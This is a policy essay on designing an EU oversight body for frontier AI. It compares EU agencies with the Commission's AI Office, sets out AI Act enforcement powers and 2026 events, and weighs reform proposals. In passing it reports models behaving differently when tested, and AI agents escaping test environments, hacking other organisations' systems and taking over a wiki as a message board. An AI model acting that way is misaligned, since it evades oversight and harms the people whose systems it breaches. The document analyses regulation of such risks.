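# What EU Regulatory Agencies Teach About Designing an Oversight Body for Frontier AI

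## EU agencies and the problem of overseeing frontier AI

The European Union regulates medicines, aircraft, food, chemicals and much of finance with the help of specialised public agencies that are separate from the European Commission, the EU's executive. No such agency exists for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself through its AI Office, and has been able to enforce the rules on them since 2 August 2026. This arrangement is open to dispute. An oversight body (any public body that checks whether frontier AI developers meet safety obligations) could take several legal forms, and the EU has tried most of them in other industries. The medicines agency, for example, has operated since 1995.

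### What an EU agency is and who runs it

An EU agency is a body that EU legislation sets up for a specialised task. It is separate from the Commission and has its own legal personality, which means it hires its own staff and acts in its own name. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, counts 33 of these "decentralised" agencies in its *Annual report on EU agencies for the 2024 financial year* (2025). The report also covers six executive agencies, which run spending programmes for the Commission over a fixed period, and four other bodies with their own mandates. Together the 43 bodies had a budget of €5.3 billion in 2024.

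A Commission department has no such separate existence. Its officials work for the Commission, its decisions are the Commission's, and the Commission can reorganise it at will. Only the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, can create a decentralised agency. They do so on a proposal from the Commission and for an indefinite period. The European Court of Auditors' *Future of EU agencies* (2020) found only one closure in the agencies' history, the European Agency for Reconstruction in 2008. In 2013 the Commission proposed merging the EU's police training college into Europol, the police agency, but the Parliament refused. The EU therefore seldom reverses a decision to move a task from a department to an agency.

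The usual argument for creating an agency is technical. The Commission has reasoned that a specialised body attracts specialists more easily and builds up expertise that a general administration would struggle to keep. Before proposing an agency, the Commission should compare it with the alternatives: doing the work itself, leaving it to cooperation between governments, contracting it out, or widening the mission of an existing agency. The European Court of Auditors found three cases in which politicians had decided on a new agency before anyone had made this comparison.

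An agency's management board sets strategy, adopts the budget, appoints the executive director and monitors performance. Most boards have 30 to 35 members, one for each member state plus one or more from the Commission. The Parliament appoints voting members to a few boards, including those of the medicines and chemicals agencies. The executive director runs the agency from day to day and reports to the board. In the science-based agencies, expert committees make the technical judgments. EMA, the medicines agency, has seven committees and draws on several thousand experts from across Europe. At EFSA, the food agency, a scientific panel adopts each opinion by majority and records any minority view.

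The Commission holds few votes on these boards but has much more influence than those votes give it, because it proposes the budget and staffing plan of every agency not funded entirely by fees. The Parliament and the Council then adopt those budgets. Parliamentary committees also question the directors and discuss their annual reports, though the auditors concluded in 2020 that the committees focus on money and compliance and pay little attention to how well an agency does its job.

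Giving member states a majority on agency boards can also weaken supervision. At the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, the highest decision-making body consists of the heads of the member states' own regulators. The European Court of Auditors judged this arrangement suitable for writing common rules but less suitable for supervision, because national supervisors are reluctant to sanction their peers. An AI agency with the same kind of board could have the same problem, particularly if the firms it oversees are based in a few member states.

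### Six bodies compared

Five agencies do work that resembles overseeing frontier AI in some respect. The banking supervision arm of the European Central Bank (ECB) is a useful comparison, although the ECB is an EU institution and not an agency.

| Body | Founding date | What prompted it | Task | Advises or decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Regulation 1993; opened 26 January 1995 | No single crisis; a wish for one EU-wide route to authorisation | Evaluates medicines and monitors their safety | Advises; the Commission authorises |
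| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Regulation July 2002; opened 28 September 2003 | No single crisis; states read shared standards differently | Certifies aircraft designs; drafts safety rules | Decides on certificates; advises on rules |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | 28 January 2002 | Food crises of the late 1990s | Assesses risks in food and animal feed | Advises only |
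| European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) | 1 June 2007 | No single crisis; thin knowledge of older chemicals | Registers chemicals, checks companies' files, assesses risks | Decides narrow technical matters; the Commission decides on bans |
| European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) | 1 January 2011 | The financial crisis | Drafts technical standards; supervises credit rating agencies directly | Decides on the firms it supervises; advises on rules |
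| ECB banking supervision (not an agency) | 4 November 2014 | The euro area's banking and debt crisis | Supervises the euro area's largest banks | Decides |

Only half of the six agencies were created in response to a crisis. The DTU National Food Institute's *The European Food Safety Authority EFSA* traces the food agency to mad cow disease and the Belgian dioxin scandal, from which Europe concluded that the people who assess a risk should not also manage it. Schammo's *The European Securities and Markets Authority* recounts that ESMA and its sister authorities followed the financial crisis and the advice of an expert group the Commission convened in 2008.

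The history of aviation regulation is less dramatic, but it may be closer to the situation in AI. European states had already developed common standards through a group called the Joint Aviation Authorities. But they interpreted those standards differently, which, according to EASA (2013), made regulation less efficient and compliance more expensive.

EU regulators used to know little about most chemicals on sale, because companies had to do fairly rigorous testing only on substances introduced after 1981. The law that created ECHA, known as REACH, moved the burden of proof from governments to industry, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the European Chemicals Agency* (2007). A company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must now register it and supply the safety information itself.

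Some of these agencies advise on some matters and decide others. EFSA is the simpler case, since it neither authorises products nor enforces food law. EMA coordinates the scientific assessment of a medicine, but the Commission makes the final decision, as the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology notes. EASA issues, suspends and revokes the certificates an aircraft type needs to fly, but it only gives the Commission opinions on the rules behind those certificates. ESMA has stronger powers over credit rating agencies, the firms that grade the safety of debt. It can order them to end an infringement, temporarily forbid them to issue ratings and, as a last resort, withdraw their registration, according to a summary on Parltrack, a database that follows EU legislation.

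ECHA decides some technical questions alone, such as whether a company must provide more data about a substance. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would give the agency its own founding law, describes even these powers as strictly limited, because EU law restricts what the legislator may delegate to any agency.

### Why frontier AI is hard to oversee

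A handful of companies develop frontier models and employ many of the people who understand those models best, so a government has to turn to these companies for expertise. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known early arguments for regulation, called for safety standards, government visibility into AI development and ways of enforcing compliance. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their involvement does not discredit the proposal, which judged self-regulation insufficient and asked for more government intervention.

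The paper sets out three problems. The models of 2023 are long obsolete; the problems have outlived them.

Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's average performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly, though researchers dispute how often this really happens. Nobody can test for everything that a general-purpose model might do. The list of things to test for also keeps changing after release, because users find new ways to get better results from a model. In one early case, they found that simply asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems.

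Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but these safeguards are fallible, and determined users look for wording that gets around them. The same capability can also be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. For example, a model that writes good advertising copy can write good propaganda.

Frontier AI capabilities also spread quickly. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on public websites. A regulator that finds a fault after a model's weights have spread this way cannot recall the copies.

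An oversight body would also have to deal with frequent model releases and tests that are not yet standardised. Developers release new models every few months, and sometimes faster, so a year-long review may end after the model has left the market. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do, and its result depends heavily on the testers' skill, the tools they give the model and how long they try. If testers don't find a dangerous capability, the model may lack it or they may have missed it. Regulators of medicines and aircraft also face uncertainty, but they have had decades to agree on what a satisfactory test looks like.

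### How an industry can capture its regulator

All of this leaves a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. That dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry at the public's expense. Capture can occur without bribery, and a decision that pleases a company is not proof of it, since the evidence may have supported the company. Capture can happen in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

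Money is the most visible way for industry to influence a regulator. A regulator funded by fees from the firms it supervises may hesitate to refuse them, or may come to treat them as customers. EMA, EASA, ECHA and ESMA all get part of their income from fees, whereas EFSA relies on the EU budget. Individual experts can also have financial ties to industry, through shares or consultancy work, that don't appear in the agency's accounts.

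Career prospects are a less visible source of influence on officials. An official who hopes to join a company in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it now, and one who has just left a company may still see issues as former colleagues do. This influence could be unusually strong in frontier AI because few employers can offer specialists comparable work.

Even an honest regulator may depend on industry for information and see only what a company has measured and chosen to hand over. REACH created some of this dependence on purpose by making companies produce and pay for the safety data. That is fair and spares the public a huge expense, but it also means the agency starts from the company's own account of its product. Powers to demand more data and the ability to run independent tests both help.

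Shared outlook is the hardest channel to police because it gives people no specific interest to declare. People who trained in the same departments, use the same methods and attend the same conferences tend to worry about and overlook the same things. Hiring from industry fixes a shortage of expertise but can make this problem worse. For frontier AI, information and shared outlook are probably the most worrying channels, because so much of the field's knowledge of safety testing developed inside the companies or close to them.

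### Three tests for an oversight body

These difficulties suggest three tests for any proposed body, and for the record of any existing one.

The first test is credible evaluation. The body must be able to find out for itself whether a model is dangerous or a company's safety case holds up, and an informed outsider would have to believe its answer. The second test is resistance to industry influence, since even a body with excellent scientists can give in to pressure. It must reach and publish the same finding even if the company dislikes it, and this has to hold for all four channels. The third test is speed, meaning whether the body can reach a finding, and act on it, while the finding still matters.

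The tests conflict, because thorough evaluation takes time and keeping industry at a distance excludes many of the people who could do the evaluating. An EU agency's ordinary procedures also look least promising on speed. The European Court of Auditors found that agencies drafted their annual work programmes about 18 months before the year began, and identified this as a particular problem for agencies in volatile fields.

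Starting a new agency is also slow, even once the law exists. EMA's founding regulation dates from 22 July 1993, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *European Medicines Agency*, and the agency opened a year and a half later. EASA needed 14 months. For ECHA, the Commission planned on a year between the law's entry into force and full operation, and lent it 40 officials. A frontier AI agency would face a similar delay after the Parliament and the Council finished negotiating, and several generations of models could appear in the meantime.

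### The limits of comparing sectors

Lessons from other sectors are analogies, and they apply best to questions of organisation: who funds the regulator, where its experts come from, who holds the data, and who can overrule its decisions. These questions are much the same for a drug and a language model. Lessons about testing methods apply much less well, because frontier AI differs from drugs and aircraft in ways that affect testing.

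Regulators weigh a medicine's benefits and risks for its stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to weigh them against. An aircraft type mostly stays as certified, and changes to its design need fresh approval. Customers can retrain a released model on their own data or connect it to new tools, which may change its capabilities without anyone applying for approval. Authorities can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug from pharmacies, but they cannot recall a model whose weights are on the internet.

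Unlike drugs, AI models can also respond to being tested. They sometimes behave differently under testing than in use, which Anderljung and colleagues described as a known phenomenon in 2023, so a good laboratory result is weaker evidence for a model than for a tablet or a turbine.

Caseloads also differ, and a frontier AI body's would be easier to handle. In 2007 the Commission expected companies to send ECHA about 180,000 preliminary registrations in six months. A frontier AI body would deal with a few firms and could know each of them well, as a bank supervisor does, but such close contact would also create a risk of regulatory capture.

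Finally, it is harder to tell whether an AI regulator is succeeding. EASA is one of the few EU agencies with a clear measure of its effect, the number of people who die in plane crashes in the EU. The gravest harms people fear from frontier AI are catastrophes that have not happened, so a year without one would not show whether the regulator was effective or just lucky.

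## What the AI Office can do and what it has done

The EU already has an oversight body for frontier AI, the AI Office. It can demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and it can test the model. The Office is part of the Commission, which can then fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or order it to withdraw the model. By early December 2026 the Commission had publicly used only the power to demand information.

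### A function of the Commission

The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision of 24 January 2024, a few months before the Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act. The Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission (SpringLex, *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*). The Office is therefore not an EU agency and has no legal personality, management board or founding regulation of its own.

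Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use that power. The article also leaves the Commission free to reorganise the Office like any other department.

The Office's officials investigate, but the Commission formally decides whether to demand access to a model, order its withdrawal or impose a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This arrangement avoids the handover that EMA's opinions go through, because the people who test an AI model already work for the Commission.

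The disadvantage is that the Commission has other aims besides safety. The Office's lead scientific adviser, Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, is to support innovation and adoption as well as testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Most of the leading developers are American, and in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), Help Net Security expects the new powers to strain relations with them further. The AI Office's evaluators lack the separation from risk managers that EFSA's scientists have.

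### The powers, article by article

The powers exist to enforce two sets of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, loss of human control or help with biological weapons, and must report serious incidents. Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the Act to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is located.

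Article 91 allows the Commission to request documents and information. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. False, incomplete or misleading answers can also bring a fine (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to answer honestly, but the Office still has to notice when an answer leaves something out.

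Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted less than two weeks before its enforcement powers began, sets out the details. The Commission can ask for access to the model through the ordinary programming interface, and for access to its source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. In principle, its testers can have every level of access that the company's own employees have.

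White-box access of this kind matters because a tester who only sees a refusal may not know whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or has a safeguard that a determined user could remove. The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging of the testers' activity, which could otherwise show the company what its regulator was looking for.

These are strong formal powers, but the Office needs evaluators to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf.

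Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so the Office would have to do the testing first. Cornelißen writes that the Commission usually begins with a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. That may be the quickest way to fix a problem, but it also lets the company negotiate its own remedy in private.

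Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can fine it for refusing to give access to a model, as well as for breaching the safety and transparency duties. A company could therefore be fined for obstructing an evaluation even if the Office never proved that its model was dangerous.

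Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the documents behind those findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file under confidentiality terms. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case, but can reopen it if the company gave misleading information or the model's risks change significantly.

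### No approval before release

Unlike the rules for medicines and aircraft, the AI Act has no general approval stage for models. A developer assesses its own model, prepares the documents and decides when to release it. It can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way.

According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate a model before release, but the developer does not have to wait for the evaluation. The Commission's closest power to a veto is ordering interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market before any formal case has begun. Its procedural rules require urgency, a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act before it can order these measures. Officials therefore could not block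 a release merely because they had not finished testing the model.

The lack of an approval stage puts the burden of acting on the regulator, whereas REACH puts it on the company. An approval stage could delay harmless models for months, especially while tests remain unsettled. But without one, developers don't have to stop at a fixed point and satisfy the Office, and the Office has to notice a dangerous model in time.

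### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and national authorities on systemic risks, evaluation methods and which models belong in the systemic-risk category, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The Commission announced the panel's members in June 2026, and they serve two-year terms. Separate rules govern their independence from AI companies. The panel first met before enforcement began in August.

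Article 90 of the AI Act also lets the panel send the Office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The panel has to describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to request information or evaluate the model, after informing the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

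An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but it puts a warning from outside scientists in writing, which makes it harder for officials to claim later that nobody told them. Alerts would be most useful if the panel's members could see inside the models, which the Commission can arrange by appointing them directly as evaluators. Otherwise they have to rely largely on what companies publish and on their own research.

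Unlike the panel, which is meant to be independent of companies, the Advisory Forum gives them a formal voice. Its members come from industry, start-ups, academia and civil society. The EU agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights have permanent seats, as do the standardisation bodies. The Forum also has a broader job than the panel, advising on the whole Act, including technical standards.

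### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Office's remit grew just before enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 8 July, mainly to simplify it and give companies more time. The regulation postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

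The important change for the Office concerned AI systems, the products that developers build on top of models. The original Act already let the Office supervise a system if the same company had made the underlying model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to centralise enforcement for these systems and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament. The final law gives the Office exclusive competence over both groups, with exceptions for uses such as the administration of justice (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 75*). National authorities supervise most other systems.

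A good argument for this is that OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so a regulator that could examine only the models would miss risks from the tools and instructions OpenAI adds. Many member states were also slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

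Some of the Office's new work does not concern frontier risks. It now also has to check whether chatbots identify themselves as machines and whether companies label deepfakes, and complaints about these matters are likely to be much more common than evidence of a model escaping control. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of the Omnibus because it considered the amendments technical, so there is no published comparison of this arrangement with the alternatives.

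Member states' governments were wary of giving the Office so much power. An early compromise text in the Council would have required it to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion that a company had broken the rules. The second version made this optional, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The same draft let companies ignore a "simple request" for information, although they could still be fined for supplying distorted data.

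The Council's draft weakened the Office in some ways but strengthened it in others, giving inspectors access to companies' premises, documents, employees and data, with powers similar to those in competition cases. Of all these changes, replacing the duty to investigate with a choice probably matters most for industry influence. A small office needs to choose its cases, since a duty to pursue every reasonable suspicion could overwhelm it with minor ones. But a regulator that may decline to investigate is easier to lobby, because a company only has to persuade it to do nothing.

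The draft applied to AI systems, but the Commission has similar discretion over models. Under its procedural rules of July 2026, it "may" open proceedings against a provider.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Before August the Commission had to rely on persuasion. In late May its officials were planning to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos, then the company's most advanced model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

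Over the following months several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face, and he urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

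The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. It is consistent with what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv on 26 August, that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week.

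*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. One set of questions, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal enquiries. The other, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models.

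The Commission's safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These are sensible questions for a regulator that cannot test everything itself, but the answers are the companies' own descriptions of their practices.

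Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. The companies that talked to the regulator most may therefore have faced the fewest formal demands at first, even though their models probably mattered most. Informal contact can be faster and franker than a legal request, but it leaves outsiders little to check and does not carry the same threat of a fine for a misleading answer.

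The Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a wiki and used it as a message board. AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report and said the EU had seen "many losses of control recently". He would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about this one weeks before the public did.

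On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission has not presented this testing as an evaluation under Article 92.

In October the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had also received formal requests. The Office had judged that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

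As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any formal proceeding, Article 92 evaluation or fine against a provider of a general-purpose model. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. Formal cases against both could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would be about five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

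Any case would face legal doubt because the incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research activities. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts have questioned how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

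The Commission could argue that the incidents count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. If the courts rejected that argument, the Office could have little authority over a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Requiring approval before sale would not necessarily close this gap, because a model can escape from a laboratory long before its developer applies.

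## Four proposals for a frontier AI oversight body

Critics and supporters of the AI Office have made four main proposals for changing it or adding to it. The first would move its powers to a separate EU agency, and the second would strengthen it inside the Commission. The third would license private organisations to do much of the checking. The fourth would create public evaluators who test the models themselves and have standing access to the developers. The first two proposals differ on who should hold legal power and the last two on who should examine the models, so a government could decide either question separately.

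### A separate EU agency

The idea of an agency is older than the AI Office. In November 2022 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members steering the AI Act through the Parliament, proposed an independent "AI Office" with its own legal personality, funding and staff. It would have replaced the AI Board in the Commission's draft. The final law kept the Board, and the name "AI Office" went to a part of the Commission.

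DIGITAL SME, a lobby group for small technology companies, liked the plan. Its paper *The case for an EU AI Agency* argues that AI advances quickly and is hard to understand from outside, so the EU needs a central body of experts with a wider role than the Board's. The agency could issue binding decisions on technical standards and train national authorities. The group also wanted it to help small companies find funding and reduce Europe's dependence on foreign AI, which is a much broader task than supervising a few frontier developers.

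Pavlidis (2025) returned to the idea in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, after the AI Office had opened. Pavlidis explores how an agency could make policy more coherent, improve risk assessment and help the EU cooperate with other countries, and argues that an agency would also serve Europe's technological sovereignty.

By 2026 the main argument for an agency had become that the Commission is vulnerable to political pressure. The Commission proposes laws, enforces them and negotiates trade with other governments, so a foreign government can threaten tariffs to get a case dropped. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, say this has already happened. In 2025, after US tariff threats, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. In early 2026, they write, Commission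 President Ursula von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine against Google that officials had already prepared. Officials may also enforce the rules less strictly against a company before anyone has threatened them. EU law often requires national regulators, such as data protection authorities, to be independent, but it doesn't require this of the Commission.

Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) illustrates the problem with simple game theory. Enforcing a rule against an American company brings the EU a benefit B. A retaliatory tariff costs the EU D, which is larger than B, and also hurts the United States. Normally the EU enforces and the United States does not retaliate, because retaliating would only add to its own losses. But if Washington can credibly commit to retaliating every time, enforcement leaves the EU with B − D, which is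 negative, while not enforcing leaves it with zero, so the EU stops enforcing. An agency concerned only with enforcement would ignore D and enforce the rule, so Washington would have less to gain from making the threat. The EU would still bear the cost of the tariff if Washington retaliated anyway.

The evidence that independence improves enforcement is more mixed than the theory suggests. According to Bruegel, studies of utility and financial regulators found either better results or no significant effect. In 30 OECD countries, competition authorities with more formal independence had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Other research found that the benefit disappears when governments grant independence on paper but keep some control in practice.

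Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, and Koomen, an independent analyst, want EU digital enforcement to become independent in stages. The EU would begin with a forum in which its digital regulators share information and coordinate cases. During the 2028–2034 EU budget period, it would turn the existing European Health and Digital Executive Agency into a Digital Enforcement Agency. This agency could investigate and audit the largest platforms and the providers of general-purpose models, and enforce the law against them. Full independence would come later, through a change to the EU treaties. They argue that converting an existing agency would be faster and cheaper than founding a new one.

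The think tank CERRE has proposed a larger European Digital Agency that could take over the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Zenner and Koomen point out that CERRE's members include several companies the agency would regulate.

Every version faces the same opposition. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* that the Commission and national governments are reluctant to give up regulatory powers, and that member states do not want to pay for a costly new body. Ireland, for example, hosts most of the large American platforms and wants to remain their regulator. Koomen told Bertuzzi that if the EU misses the current budget negotiations, the next opportunity will come in seven years.

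### A stronger AI Office inside the Commission

The Commission wants to keep its enforcement role and expand it. The record of national enforcement helps its case. In 2024 Germany's data protection authorities issued 416 fines, Spain's 281 and Italy's 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. Zenner and Koomen, who cite these figures, are critical of the Commission, but they too regard national enforcement as a failure. They describe the Commission's central powers over large platforms and general-purpose models as a response to that failure.

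A central enforcer gives a company one set of answers. It also spares smaller countries from finding specialists who can examine a frontier model. The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, which widened the Office's remit, as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden.

Commission officials also stress the advantages of keeping the people who implement a law together with those who enforce it. One product often falls under several laws. TikTok's recommendation system, for instance, must comply with the AI Act and with EU rules on data protection, audiovisual media and online platforms. If the officials responsible for these laws work for the same institution, they can in principle share evidence and avoid contradictory orders. Zenner and Koomen reply that in practice the AI Office and the Commission's platform teams have struggled to coordinate even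 on shared problems such as deepfakes.

The Commission has also acted against powerful companies despite American pressure. In 2025, it found that Apple and Meta had broken the Digital Markets Act and that X had broken the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Bruegel acknowledges that, as of March 2026, there was no evidence that the Commission had enforced its digital rules incorrectly. This lack of evidence supports the Commission less than it seems to, because outsiders can rarely prove that a regulator should have opened a case it didn't.

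Bruegel recommends an independent agency to enforce the Digital Services Act, but finds that separating enforcement from the Commission may be unsuitable for the AI Act at present. It reasons that an agency would be justified if it both improved enforcement and was legally and technically feasible, but that both conditions are unlikely to be met at once for the AI Act.

Supporters of a stronger Office accept that it needs more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares it with the Commission's Digital Services Act team, which had a larger staff and could draw on years of experience in competition cases. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

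Legal scholars have also proposed clarifying the Office's legal status and merging its advisory bodies. A merger would reduce duplication, but it would have to reconcile the Scientific Panel's independence with the companies' seats on the Advisory Forum.

The Commission could also coordinate its own departments better. Ryan and colleagues, whose plan Zenner and Koomen summarise, propose a taskforce of senior officials from the departments that enforce digital law. The Commission could set it up quickly because it would need no new legislation. However, the Commission, which also has other political aims, would still make the final decisions on AI companies.

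### Licensed private evaluators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments are poorly equipped to write technical rules for AI. Legislation is slow, and few officials can turn a general aim such as safety into a test that a model passes or fails. Governments have therefore left much of the detail to outside standard-setting organisations, in which industry has strong influence. Hadfield and Clark object that many of these seemingly technical choices are decisions about how much risk the public should bear. They want elected governments to make those decisions and private specialists to work out how to enforce them.

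In their model, a government sets the result it wants, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that they can achieve it. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The government audits the regulators to check that they achieve the result, and sets rules to keep competition between them fair.

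Competition is supposed to produce better tools as well as lower costs. A private regulator could, for example, build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI performs. Hadfield and Clark believe the public sector is unlikely to build such technology. Private regulators could also work in many countries at once, with a licence from each. This would help where governments cannot agree on common rules but will recognise one another's tests.

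Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. They don't claim that it suits every situation. The idea has since gained prominent supporters, including Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who called in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies. Schmidt had long favoured leaving AI regulation to industry. Clark's role deserves the same caution as Schmidt's, since Anthropic would be a customer of the regulators Clark proposes.

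In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) adapts the idea to American law and makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models, while developers that chose not to participate could still be sued, as they can now.

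Ball thinks lawsuits are a bad way to govern this kind of misuse. People can use general intelligence for almost anything, so it is hard to say which harms a developer should have foreseen, and a judge or jury would have to decide afterwards how careful the developer should have been. A private body could set a standard in advance and change it as models change. Ball also expects AI to transform regulation by writing new tests and monitoring developers automatically, and wants several bodies to experiment with methods rather than one government regulator to choose for everyone.

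Developers could choose the most lenient regulator, and Ball's main safeguard against this is to make them share the consequences. If two developers use the same lax regulator and one causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and both developers then lose their legal protection. Each therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

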